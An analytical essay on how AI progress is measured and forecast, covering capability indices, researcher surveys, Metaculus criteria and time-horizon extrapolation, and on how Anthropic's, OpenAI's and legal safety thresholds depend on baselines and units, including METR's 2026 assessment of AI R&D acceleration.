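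Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, make claims about both the order of models and the size of the differences between them. They looked at 12,668 academic papers that tested language models and found that the median paper's models were 10.45 ECI points behind the best one available at the time of testing. Their claim that researchers usually test weaker models is about order. They also report that the gap is growing by 4.07 points a year, which is meaningful only if a point measures the same difference everywhere on the scale. Expressing the gap in months would avoid that assumption.

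Researchers can reasonably report a rate of change in the scale's own units, along with the tests and curve used to estimate it. Epoch AI estimated that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with an interval from 0.45 to 0.67. When it left out tests at random, 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. This suggests that no single test affects the estimate much, but leaving out tests at random cannot reveal a fault that most of them share.

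Comparing rates between fields is harder still. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, but its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales both to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. Their equal growth is therefore a result of the scaling. The indices can still show that a particular model is unusually good at mathematics.

Acceleration is the hardest claim to support, because it compares rates from different parts of the scale. Epoch AI's method found a break in April 2024, when progress went from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. Epoch AI then tested the method's reliability on artificial data. When every model's progress doubled in speed and the scores were moderately noisy, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. But when there was no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average,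 and up to 54% under some conditions. Epoch AI did not test what happens if the assumed curve is wrong, which is Lewis's main concern.

An apparent acceleration on a linked scale is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that progress has sped up. This matters if a company uses acceleration as a safety trigger. Testers could check whether the acceleration also appears on individual tests that models from before and after its apparent start have all taken, with scores well away from 0 and 100%. This avoids the errors that come from joining tests, though the result still depends on the choice of curve. Such tests are rare, and Epoch AI found that a shortage of tests covering a wide enough range of models was the main obstacle in its own study of the acceleration.

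## How the choice of tasks changes forecasts

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do everything people do. The combined forecast of one randomly chosen group, asked about tasks, gave a 50% chance by 2047. That of another group, asked about occupations, gave a 50% chance by 2116. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported both dates in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* but could not explain the 69-year gap.

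### Every task or every occupation

The task group estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", while the occupation group estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both groups were told to ignore jobs such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

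Taken literally, the two dates are in the wrong order. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. AI Impacts had found the same order in 2016 (2061 for tasks, 2136 for occupations) and in 2022 (2060 and 2164).

Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so those asked about occupations may have allowed for the possibility of a catastrophe. In the LessWrong post *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a former AI Impacts employee doubts that many of them did. The words "full automation of labor" may also have made people think of machines actually replacing workers, despite the instruction to consider feasibility rather than adoption.

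Another possibility is that people counted physical work in occupations but not in tasks. However, the occupation group was also asked to name existing jobs that would be among the last to be automated, and the most common answers were in computing and mathematics, which counts against this explanation.

The most convincing explanation is that the groups pictured different things. Before the main question, most people in the task group had considered four tasks from a list of 39, which included folding laundry and writing a hit song. The occupation group had considered truck drivers, retail salespeople, surgeons and AI researchers. Forecasts for surgeons and AI researchers were later than for any of the 39 tasks. People may also think of a task as narrow and well specified, whereas a job includes vague responsibilities. The LessWrong post's best guess is similar.

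The gap between tasks and occupations appears in the raw answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that when people were asked how many years it would take for the chance to reach 50%, the median answer was 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations. The exact year 2116 is much less well supported, because half the occupation group instead gave probabilities for set dates. The latest date was 50 years away, and the median probability for it was 10%. Estimating a date for 50% from those answers requires fitting a curve and extending it well beyond them.

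The second difference in wording changes forecasts even when the definition stays the same. When asked about tasks, people who gave probabilities for set years implied a wait of 34 years, while people who gave years for set probabilities implied 17. Adamczewski combines the answers about tasks and occupations, and makes other changes to the method, to get a median of 2073. Using the combined median stops people from quoting only the earlier date, as most have done, but it averages the answers to what were probably two different questions, so I would rather see both dates.

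Respondents seem to pay less attention to the details of a definition. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked respondents in 2019 when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The median date was 2060. The 2016 survey, which required *every* task, gives 2058 when analysed the same way, so dropping the hardest tenth of tasks did not bring the date forward. However, 49 people from the 2016 survey answered the stricter question again in 2019, and their date was 2076. One would expect a stricter question to give a later date, but the group is too small to settle whether it does.

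AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers again in December 2024. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that their median date for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. He says AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. In the 2023 survey, the forecast for this task was about 2050, three years later than the forecast for AI being able to do every task. Few people answered both questions, so individuals did not necessarily contradict themselves.

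*Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a more recent survey by the AI Futures Project, in which the median forecast for "every cognitive task" was 2030. Leaving out physical work probably makes the date earlier, but the respondents were different people answering after years of rapid progress, so the wording cannot explain the whole 17-year difference from 2047.

### Metaculus's lists of tests

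Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has a question about "weakly general" AI. In a copy from 2023, the question begins with surveys of when researchers expect high-level machine intelligence, then replaces that idea with a list of tests. A second question, about the first "general" AI, has a harder list. Both lists are fixed, and each requires a single system to pass every test.

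| Question | Test | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Organisers last held the Loebner contest in 2019; AI passes some short Turing tests |
| Weakly general | 90% on WinoGrande or a similar language test | Epoch AI's first capability scale implied about 93% for GPT-5 |
| Weakly general | 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers | GPT-4 beat the score in 2023, but outsiders cannot check its training data |
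| Weakly general | Explore the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Specialised programs had mastered the game by 2018, with far more practice |
| General | Two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, and judges trying to expose the machine | Much harder than the short tests AI has passed |
| General | Average 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and at least 75% in each subject | Leading models have averaged over 90% since 2024 |
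| General | 90% on interview-level programming problems from a 2021 test | Developers now mostly report harder coding tests |
| General | Assemble a detailed model car from instructions | One demonstration would be enough |

Fixed task lists can become too easy in some places and too hard in others for reasons that have little to do with general ability. The Loebner contest has stopped, though the question remains usable without it because of the words "of the type". The limit on SAT papers made sense in 2020 but would now exclude almost any model trained on the web, however good it is at mathematics. The rule about each MMLU subject depends on the answer key, so a system that answered every question correctly would fail if the key were wrong for more than a quarter of the questions in one subject.

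The forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* was April 2030 in early 2025, had moved to June 2033 by October 2025, and was 15 April 2030 in early December 2026. The benefit of a fixed list is that swings like these should come from changes in opinion, or in who is forecasting, rather than in the tasks.

But people may not be forecasting the listed tests. In December 2026, the main factors that users listed on the question's page included reliable AI agents, funding, chip exports and a war over Taiwan. Users didn't mention the Turing test or the model car in any of them. These factors look like reasons to expect AGI in the ordinary sense to arrive earlier or later. On the prediction market Manifold, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that its creator would not want to call the winning system AGI. That market was tiny and depends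 on one person's judgement, but the worry that the criteria are too weak is reasonable. The forecast date is hard to interpret if forecasters go by the question's title while the criteria decide the answer.

### Extrapolating a time horizon

Another way to forecast is to extend a trend. Suppose we want to know when AI will have a time horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, then

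days needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

This illustration uses METR's figures from early 2026 and is not a current forecast. On the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes, and the doubling time since 2023 was 165.3 days. At that rate, the horizon would reach the target of 10,020 minutes in 165.3 × log₂(10,020/289), or 846 days. On the revised tasks, the horizon was 320 minutes and the doubling time was 130.8 days, which gives 650 days. Counted from the model's release on 24 November 2025, the forecast date moves from March 2028 to September 2027.

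About nine-tenths of the difference comes from the doubling time, which changed mainly because the new tasks lowered the estimates for older models. The year in which the trend starts matters even more:

| Start of trend | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,003 days (August 2028) | 974 days (July 2028) |
| 2023 | 846 days (March 2028) | 650 days (September 2027) |
| 2024 | 558 days (June 2027) | 442 days (February 2027) |

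Revising the tasks hardly changes the forecast date if the trend starts in 2019. With the revised tasks, starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2019 brings the date forward by almost a year and a half. Reporting only one of these six dates hides the choice of tasks and start year from readers.

The forecast also depends on the required success rate. In METR's formula, requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds 2/β doublings, where β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At the revised doubling time, this delays the forecast date by 262 days if β is 1 and by 523 days if β is 0.5.

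Later results were above the trend. Opus 4.6 was released ten weeks after Opus 4.5. The revised 2023 trend implied about 8 hours for it, while METR estimated about 12, though the wide interval around METR's estimate includes 8. Todd notes that AI reached three hours at 80% success in April 2026.

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable even on the revised tasks, so neither task list could have settled a forecast of 167 hours. A result from METR's November update would come from a third list, so anyone who bets on such an extrapolation should say in advance which later list will count.

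### Scoring forecasts against results

Todd's October 2026 review of 18 months of forecasts concludes that almost everyone expected too little. It includes his own forecasts for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (2025), a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy that he joined in August 2025.

| Measure | Todd's forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
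| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 6 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of leading AI companies | $225 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026 |

Todd counts the first two as misses and the other three as within his intervals. He had not expected scores on FrontierMath to reach 97% until 2030.

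Ordinary corrections to a test after a forecast are far too small to explain a miss like the one on FrontierMath. Suppose AI would have scored only 32% on the original problems. If the test maker had replaced some of them with new ones that AI always solves, the replacements would have to make up 91% of the test to raise the score to about 94% (0.91 × 100 + 0.09 × 32 ≈ 94). If the test maker had instead removed faulty problems that AI always failed, it would have had to remove about two-thirds of the original set. The score had also passed 32% within about four months of the forecast.

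Training on similar problems is harder to rule out, but by October AI had solved hundreds of open problems, which had no answers to memorise. So I think most of the gap between the forecast and the result reflected real ability in mathematics. It does not show that AI was three times as good as expected at work in general.

LiveCodeBench Pro is a less straightforward comparison because its makers keep adding new contest problems, so a forecast about it is partly a forecast of how hard those problems will be. Settling this case with the same arithmetic would require scores on the problems that existed in August 2025.

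Todd gives two reasons for his early mistakes. First, he did not know whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a rate halfway between the old and new trends. This is the same choice as the starting year in the table above. Second, he underestimated how quickly low scores can rise, because going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. That is roughly right for low scores on an S-shaped curve, where both steps about double the odds of a correct answer, but it is wrong for higher scores. Going from 47% to 94% also doubles the score, but it multiplies the odds by about 18.

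Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that forecasters in another survey came close on FrontierMath. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same group expected 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use. Epoch AI first gave the result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecasters' error from 6.3 points to 12.6.

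Forecasts about people's actual work were more accurate. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Most also correctly predicted that there would be no large effects on GDP or employment yet. A forecaster can therefore be far too cautious about a fixed test and nearly right about current work, a difference that can't be seen in a review that scores only one kind of question.

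### How to word a forecast question

1. Freeze the task list and give its version. Keep a copy of the tasks and the grading rules, and say whether corrections to the answer key will count. New tasks should not count unless the question is about a list that changes.
2. Name the weights and the pass mark. "Most tasks" could mean most tasks on the list, most working hours or most of the wage bill.
3. State the conditions, including cost, time, success rate and any help the AI may have. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), for example, includes a prediction that AI would play Pokémon or a similarly difficult game as well as a typical ten-year-old, with no special training and only general-purpose software around the model.
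4. Say what happens if the test maker withdraws the test, stops running it or finds that it has saturated. The question can name a substitute or become void, but forecasters need to know which before they answer.
5. Ask for the number you intend to report. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that panelists had to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each of three scenarios in 2030, and that the institute then presented the answers as the scenarios' probabilities. Someone certain that 23% of panelists will pick a scenario does not think it has a 23% chance of happening. It also helps to ask half the forecasters for dates and half for probabilities, since the two formats give such different answers.
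6. Add a question about the work people will be doing on the date in question. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked people how much of their *current* work AI could do by 2030. Over half of Anthropic's staff, but only 5% of American workers, put the share at 80% or more. "Current" here means work in 2026, so this is a fixed basket. The matching question would ask how much of their work in 2030 AI will be able to do.

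A question about the Remote Labor Index, the test based on freelance projects, could follow these rules:

> By 31 December 2028, will one AI system complete projects worth at least half the total fees in the Remote Labor Index? The test must use the same 240 projects and fees as in October 2025, except for any corrections to faulty files. The system may spend up to 24 hours and $50 on each project, and a majority of three human graders must accept the work. If nobody runs the test under these conditions during 2028, the question is void.

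The paired question would be what share of fees the same system could earn, under the same conditions, on a random sample of freelance jobs that clients post in the same categories in December 2028. If it earned 60% on the old projects and 10% on the new ones, AI could do most of the 2025 work, by value, but clients would be paying people mainly for other work.

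## Company safety thresholds tied to past years

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the precautions they will take once their models reach certain capabilities. Some of these capability thresholds are set relative to a past period. Anthropic has compared the pace of AI progress with that of 2018–2024. OpenAI uses 2024 as the baseline for its researchers, and the tools of 2021 as the baseline for its models' help with biology. The choice of date can decide whether the precautions start this year, in several years or never.

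### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 because AI that speeds up AI development could create new dangers faster than anyone can test for them. Version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) quantified the threshold, which would be met if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew as much in one year as it did in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024.

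*Effective compute* combines computing power and better methods in one figure. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines its growth between two models as the factor by which developers would have had to increase computing power to match the later model with the earlier model's methods. Anthropic estimated that, in the base period, computing power grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms were worth another 2.8-fold, and improvements after the main training another 3-fold:

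4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35-fold a year, and 35² = 1,225-fold for two years

Doubling the rate of growth means squaring the yearly factor, so 35 becomes 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. If you doubled the factor to 70 instead, the threshold would require progress only 20% faster than before (ln 70 / ln 35 = 1.2).

The years are fixed, but the rate of progress in those years is an estimate that relies on an informal figure of 3 for improvements after training. If the true figure was 2, the threshold should have been about 550-fold, and if it was 5, about 3,500-fold.

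Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in February 2026, referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic (2026) later explained that readers could take this to mean doubling either the rate of progress in overall capability or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 (2026), in April, clarified that it meant the rate of progress in overall capability.

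Version 3.1 also removed the named years. It instead compared progress with the rate Anthropic would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to AI research, and it required that automation could plausibly explain much of the doubling. On its website, Anthropic called this a clarification that did not significantly change the substance, but the policy's changelog refers to "some substantive changes". The changelog is more accurate, because the rate to expect without AI is a guess that someone has to keep revising, whereas a historical rate stays the same once estimated.

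Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the latest version in early November. To meet the threshold, progress must now be twice as fast as expected without AI and twice the fastest rate that Anthropic observed, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed significantly.

| Version | Compared with | What has to double |
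|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Average rate from early 2018 to early 2024 | Growth in effective compute |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | 2018–2024 | "AI progress" |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Rate expected without AI's help | Progress in overall capability |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | The same rate, and the fastest sustained rate before AI helped | Progress in overall capability |

Suppose capability used to rise by 10 points a year. New ideas have become harder to find, so without AI it would now rise by 6 points, but with AI's help it rises by 12. That is twice the rate expected without AI, so it meets the April threshold. But it is only 1.2 times the earlier rate, so it doesn't meet the July one.

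Anthropic explains that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady overall pace gives little reason to expect it. That aim is reasonable, but half of the company's progress in this example would come from AI, so its staff would have a lot of AI-written research to check, and the July threshold would not reflect this. The July version also requires that the trend seem *likely* to lead to more acceleration, while the April version required only that it *could*. Both changes made the threshold harder to meet, and they came one week before the date that Anthropic's next risk report covered. Giving the verdict under both wordings would show whether the revision changed the result.

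The consequences of meeting the threshold have changed too. In 2025 Anthropic promised at least enough security to stop hostile states from stealing its models. The 2026 policy lists plans, such as ambitious security research and detailed logs of Anthropic's AI development. It also recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to take on its own. The policy does commit Anthropic to an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model over the threshold.

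### OpenAI's 2021 and 2024 baselines

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, and OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

| Threshold | What AI must do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
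| Self-improvement, High | Help each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | The same researchers in 2024 |
| Self-improvement, Critical | Match a superhuman research scientist, *or* produce a new generation of models in one-fifth of the time, for several months | Equivalent progress in 2024 |

OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example of a generation and four weeks as an example of one-fifth of the time, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. If "several months" means six, OpenAI would have made two and a half years' worth of progress, at the 2024 rate, before it could confirm that it had met this criterion. OpenAI calls the criterion a lagging indicator and treats the superhuman research scientist as the leading one.

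The researchers' 2024 baseline will become harder to use. People who joined OpenAI later have no 2024 baseline there, and those who joined earlier may not remember how much they got done. If asked to work without AI for comparison, some would refuse, as happened in METR's trials of uplift.

A single year can also be unusual. The break in Epoch AI's capability index in April 2024 suggests that 2024 was a fast year. If it was, producing a generation in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024 is a much stricter test than producing one in one-fifth of the 2018–2023 average.

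### The dispute over Anthropic's August 2026 report

METR (2026) had already criticized the reasoning in Anthropic's February risk report, which concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. It found that Anthropic's staff survey was too small and had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also found that the report's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

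Anthropic's next report, published in August, still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because models had saturated the company's best task-based tests (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, blog post, 2026). The report covered models as of 15 July, including an unreleased "Model 2". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of models' ability to substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

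Once the tests had saturated, the speed of progress became more important as evidence. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public report described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

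METR was right about the wording. Nobody can measure the speed of AI progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, and Anthropic's rounding in 2025 made a larger difference. On a logarithmic scale, twice the old rate of 35-fold growth a year is 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold, or 1.94 times the old rate. Progress at 1.97 times the old rate would be about 1,100-fold a year, which is above the rounded threshold and below the exact one.

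METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but concluded that they had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early-warning threshold should be crossed before the risk becomes high.

### METR's November assessment

The review appeared on 5 November with a larger study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks and let METR interview its staff. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies have given it free use of their models.

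METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI's own help probably accounted for most of the speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. Others described the comparison differently, though none of the three accounts used 2018–2024 as the period. Chan and Huamani wrote that progress was twice as fast as a year earlier, and Cotra, who did not work on the study, wrote that it was twice as fast as over the previous twelve months.

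The main public evidence is an internal version of Epoch AI's index, so the estimate assumes that equal distances on that scale mean equal progress. The result also depends on which models are included. Adding Anthropic's latest internal models raised its estimated speed-up from a factor of about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, you could argue that capability jumped once when Mythos appeared and the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. A single jump would be weaker evidence under the July policy, because it would give less reason to expect the acceleration to continue.

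METR's finding covers well-specified tasks, but the threshold refers to overall capability. If AI was improving more slowly at messy, open-ended work, its overall acceleration would be smaller than METR's figure.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative to avoid helping other developers. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions include METR's reasons for attributing the continuing acceleration mainly to AI. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In METR's favour, Mowshowitz reports that its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

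Shortly before METR published, Anthropic said in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because it applies if Anthropic observes *or expects* a doubling. Cotra thought the company had already crossed the threshold on the observed evidence.

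Counting expected progress allows an earlier warning, which is valuable when training a model takes months. But the verdict then depends on a private forecast. Publishing the expected rate, the period it covers and the rate it is compared with would let people check the forecast later, even if the evidence behind it had to stay secret.

### How the base period and the unit change the verdict

The growth rate of Epoch AI's index rose from 0.35 units a year to 0.69 in April 2024, which shows roughly how much an older base period would matter. Nearly all of METR's comparison period comes after that change. If Anthropic's models followed the same pattern, twice their 2024–2025 rate would be about four times their earlier rate (2 × 0.69/0.35 = 3.9). Measured against the earlier rate, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would become 2.6 to 5.9. The threshold of 2 lies within METR's original range but below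 all of the new one.

This is only an illustration, because the two scales differ and the break is uncertain. If the break was real, Anthropic would have comfortably met the 2018–2024 standard by autumn 2026, but the result is too close to call using METR's comparison period.

The choice of unit can matter even more, because doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling the productivity of researchers, as Cotra shows. In Anthropic's 2025 estimate, computing power contributed 4.2-fold growth a year and better methods 8.4-fold (2.8 × 3), or about 35-fold together. Doubling that pace means 1,225-fold growth a year (35 × 35). If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, better methods would have to contribute about 290-fold, which is 2.7 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, and widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

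Researchers also need computing power to run experiments. Cotra assumes that experiments and researchers' labour matter equally and that computing power stays fixed, so the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Making discovery two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times the labour. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times. The similarity between these figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because the square-root rule is a simplification and people often overestimate how much AI helps them.

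By the same arithmetic, doubling researchers' labour would make methods improve √2 (about 1.41) times as fast and raise the overall rate of progress by about 25%. A threshold of doubled productivity would therefore take effect much earlier than one of doubled progress, which is why the April clarification mattered.

| What has to speed up | Compared with | Estimate for Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Threshold | Met? |
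|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' work | Working without AI | About 12, by their own account | 2 | Almost certainly |
| AI progress | Before April 2024 | About 4 (2.6 to 5.9) | 2 | Probably |
| AI progress | March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 (1.3 to 3) | 2 | Too close to call |
| AI progress, by OpenAI's Critical standard | 2024, using METR's period as a stand-in | About 2 (1.3 to 3) | 5 | No |

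METR's comparison period fits the July policy better than 2018–2024 would, because the policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate before AI made a significant contribution. The period is a good match only if AI contributed little to research before October 2025. If AI had already made progress 20% faster by then, twice the 2024–2025 rate would be 2.4 times the rate without AI, and Anthropic would be setting its threshold too high.

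### How each kind of base can fail

Progress unrelated to AI doing research can count towards a trigger with a fixed base. The 2025 version of Anthropic's threshold measured only how fast effective compute grew. If developers had built data centres so quickly that computing power grew 17.6-fold a year instead of 4.2-fold, with no change in methods, progress would have been 1.4 times as fast as in the base period. The 2024 break may be a real example of this, since the new reasoning models are a more likely cause than automated research.

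Whether this counts as a false alarm depends on the danger. The cause of the acceleration is crucial if the worry is that AI will improve itself faster and faster, but if governments and safety researchers may have too little time to prepare, two years of progress in one is a problem whatever caused it. Anthropic chose the first concern in 2026 when it added the condition about automation. Someone now has to establish the cause, which is harder than measuring the speed and, in METR's assessment, rests on evidence that the public cannot see.

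With a moving baseline, small increases can add up to a large one without setting off the trigger. Suppose progress each year is 1.4 times as fast as the year before, and the trigger is a doubling compared with the previous year. The trigger never goes off, even though progress after five years is 5.4 times as fast as at the start. Similarly, if Anthropic's progress stayed at its new speed, a comparison in late 2027 with the previous twelve months would show no acceleration.

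Anthropic's present wording avoids a moving baseline in principle, because it requires a comparison with a time before AI contributed significantly. But the policy doesn't specify when that time ended. As AI becomes a normal part of research, people may come to treat 2025 or 2026 as ordinary years. Anthropic could prevent this by naming the dates and publishing its estimate of the rate of progress. It could also keep the condition about automation to deal with other causes of progress.

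### Added risk compared with tools already available

Thresholds for dangerous knowledge involve the same choice. Anthropic's 2025 policy compared what a would-be attacker could achieve with a model to what they could achieve with 2023's online resources. The 2026 version still uses 2023 in its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, which refers to a world with only that year's best AI models. OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools predates ChatGPT, so its threshold counts nearly all the help that chatbots have added, while Anthropic's excludes whatever 2023 models could already provide.

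A company could instead compare its model with the tools already available on the day of release. This comparison measures *marginal risk*, the risk that one more model adds. Suppose a certain kind of attacker would succeed 1% of the time with 2021 tools, and five successive models from different companies, all without safeguards, each raise that rate by 2 percentage points.

| Model | Chance of success | Added since 2021 | Added to what was available |
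|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3% | 2 points | 2 points |
| Second | 5% | 4 points | 2 points |
| Third | 7% | 6 points | 2 points |
| Fourth | 9% | 8 points | 2 points |
| Fifth | 11% | 10 points | 2 points |

If safeguards are required for any model that adds more than 5 points to the chance of success, a fixed baseline triggers them from the third model onwards. A moving baseline never triggers them, even though the chance of success rises elevenfold.

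The case for marginal risk is that it describes what a company can prevent. Once anyone can use the fourth model freely, restricting the fifth prevents at most 2 points of risk, and the safeguards may hinder legitimate biologists. Anthropic similarly argues that if one developer paused while the rest went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

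One objection to the argument for marginal risk is that each release raises the baseline the next developer will cite. The fifth developer can point to the fourth, which could point to the third, and nobody is responsible for the total of 10 points. The argument is therefore strongest for a single decision about a model that can't be withdrawn, and weakest as a standing rule that every company follows.

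OpenAI combines the two approaches. Its biology threshold stays tied to 2021 tools, but it may lower the safeguards it requires if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the release, judge that lowering its safeguards does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

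These are real restrictions, and the public acknowledgement would at least let people object. But the requirement to be more protective than the rival weakens whenever the rival's safeguards do. The limit on overall risk also has no base date, so OpenAI could make a series of small reductions in its safeguards, each judged against a world that had already become more dangerous. A cumulative limit measured from a stated date would prevent this.

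Anthropic had a similar escape clause in 2025. In a footnote, it said that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent measures, because its contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised that in that case it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The 2026 policy omits this exception when it describes the earlier policy as a commitment to keep risk acceptable regardless of what other developers did.

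Under the 2026 policy, rivals can also cause Anthropic to raise its standards. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses that lead. If all its competitors with such models have strong protections, it will match them, again delaying if necessary. If a competitor finds a much better safeguard at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it.

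The same policy requires Anthropic to state the absolute risk in its risk reports, even when the company's own contribution is small. If marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the report. In the example above, readers of the fifth developer's report would learn about the 10 points as well as the 2. This is better than reporting only the marginal figure, but the policy still allows Anthropic to go ahead when it judges the industry's absolute risk to be high.

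## Thresholds in laws and contracts

Anthropic reworded its threshold for AI research three times between February and July 2026. Legislatures rarely revise laws that quickly, and developers need to know in advance whether a law will apply to them. The AI laws of the European Union and California therefore base their thresholds on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which developers already track.

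### The thresholds in Europe and California

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, based on evidence such as test results or the number of users.

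California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Their developers must publish a report before releasing a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
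| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Who can change it | The Commission, by a delegated act (a measure that amends details of a law) | The state legislature, by a new law |
| Who can stop a change | The European Parliament or the Council, within three months, or six if they extend the period | Either house or the governor |
| When to review it | When necessary to reflect the state of the art | Yearly, with the Department of Technology's first recommendations due by 1 January 2027 |
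| Changed by early December 2026 | Apparently not | Apparently not |

### Why the meaning of a fixed number shifts

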